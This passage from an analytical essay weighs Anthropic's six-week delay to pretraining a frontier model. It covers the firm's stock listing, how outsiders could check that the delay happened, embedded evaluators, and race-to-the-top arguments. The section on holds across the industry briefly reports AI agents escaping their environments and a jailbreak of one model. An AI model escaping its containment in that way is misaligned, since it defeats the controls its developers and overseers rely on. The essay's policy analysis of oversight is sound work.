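Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. The delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead over a Chinese developer six to twelve months behind.

A week of delay also means more lost progress than it used to. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At that rate, a complete standstill of six weeks would lose as much progress as one of 8 to 18 weeks would have in 2025. Anthropic is losing less than that because it can still improve the models it has already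 pretrained.

The same figures make the delay look less effective as a safety measure. If AI tools mostly speed up work on new abilities, as METR's findings suggest, safety researchers need more time to keep up. Six weeks is also much shorter than the multi-year delays that produce most of the benefit in Gan's model.

Anthropic has also kept selling new models. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the stock market listing. In the blogger's view, Anthropic delayed a training run that nobody can see and the general release of some newer models, but released the products that bring in money this quarter on schedule. Anthropic has not named the models it held back or given the dates, so outsiders cannot tell how much revenue that pause cost.

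### The stock market listing

Anthropic raised 81 billion dollars in its stock market listing on 19 November, the largest on record. The week before Amodei published his essay, the shares had fallen below their first price of 83 dollars. On the day he published it, they rose 15.9 percent to 106.45 dollars.

Critics see a commercial motive in this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei in September that competition can drive a race to the bottom. But he objected that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. A common slowdown could also benefit the leading company by making it harder for others to catch up.

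The rise in the share price is weak evidence about the motive. A group of stock indexes added Anthropic the same day, as Tech Trenches concedes, and funds that follow those indexes had to buy shares. Investors may also have already known about the delay. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had put off pretraining a frontier model for more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. This was probably the same delay, since the stage, main reason and timing match, but Anthropic has not said so.

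If it was the same delay, Anthropic decided on it before the listing and described it to investors as a risk to revenue. Amodei is therefore unlikely to have invented it afterwards for publicity, but he could still be accused of presenting an old decision as news. Tech Trenches, though sceptical, believes that Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

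The prospectus is also hard to reconcile with the essay. Mowshowitz read it as a warning that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own, apart from letting in evaluators. He also read it as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. Five weeks later Amodei announced a mild limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic was therefore more willing to slow down alone than Mowshowitz's reading suggested, but it has told its shareholders to expect the opposite over the long run.

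### Checking that a delay happened

Outsiders did not see Anthropic's original November date, and they may not see when training starts in January. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be part of the normal cycle. A company that has just finished pretraining one generation of models could spend the next six weeks improving them and call it a pause without losing anything.

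Others replied that such a public claim would be dangerous to fake, since an employee could expose it. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic had moved staff, which a company pausing only for show would avoid doing. Both replies have some force, but employees take a risk when they talk to outsiders, as OpenAI's dispute with three dismissed researchers shows, and a company can move staff back.

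Anthropic has let in METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as embedded evaluators, and any of them could provide better evidence by checking the training schedule and confirming the start date. They may be limited in what they can publish, however. Tech Trenches says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its November study. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully given evaluators the employee-like access they promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. A start date reveals very little about a model's design, so it should be one of the easier details to let an evaluator publish.

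### Going on if the others do

Amodei still thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains why he believes this or how he would notice that he was wrong. Without a stated test, keeping the promise to stop is left to the judgement of people whose company depends on continuing.

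RogerDearnaley defends the policy with a rough calculation. Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it first and a 60 percent chance if somebody else does. If only Anthropic stopped, the chance would be 60 percent, so RogerDearnaley argues that Anthropic should keep developing AI.

His numbers can also be used to assess a short delay. If Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70 percent. If a delay cuts its chance of being first to 45 percent, the delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a good outcome when Anthropic is first from 80 to a little over 82 percent. On these assumptions, a brief delay is easy to justify if the company learns anything useful, but a long one that lets rivals overtake it is not. The result depends on the gap between Anthropic's 80 percent and its rivals' 60 percent, which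 nobody has measured and which Anthropic's staff have reason to overestimate. The calculation also treats rivals' safety as fixed, but Anthropic may lower it by making them hurry.

Amodei thinks Anthropic makes rival companies more careful through what he calls the "Race to the Top". In his account, Anthropic shows that a careful practice is possible, and rivals copy it to avoid losing staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits mention it. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

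### Who acted, and whether rivals followed

Company managers made nine of the ten decisions in the table, and the US administration made the other. No company credited its board with any of them. The two formal delays that the chair of OpenAI's safety committee described under oath took place before May 2026, so they are separate from OpenAI's holds in August and September. Safety staff visibly played a part only in the GPT-6.1 decision, where managers listened to researchers who could not stop the release themselves.

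Three of the holds came after agents escaped their environments, and the suspension of Fable 5 came after a jailbreak was discovered. The holds on Mythos, Astra, GPT-6.1 and Anthropic's new models in the autumn resulted from tests or reviews, before any known harm. Anthropic delayed training for planning reasons, and the cause of Meta's delay is unclear. Testing thus led to holds at least as often as accidents did. But the companies in the table held back only releases before July, and every hold on training came after the Hugging Face break-in.

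There is little sign that one company's hold made another slow down. Meta launched Muse Spark in April while Anthropic was keeping Mythos from the public, as Axios reported in *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer, but each was responding to its own models' break-ins. OpenAI at least partly matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, which fits Amodei's idea that good practices spread, though admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than a delay.

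On the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI published a statement calling on every leading developer to give up superintelligence if the alternative was losing control of it. Tech Trenches notes that the statement set no numerical threshold or timetable and named nobody to enforce it.

OpenAI has complained that it paused without knowing whether its rivals applied comparable standards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of uncertainty makes a slower pace harder to sustain. Rivals cannot see that a company has delayed the start of a training run, whereas customers notice a late release. METR now works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. If both companies agreed, METR could tell each one when the other starts its next large training run, without revealing anything about either model's design.
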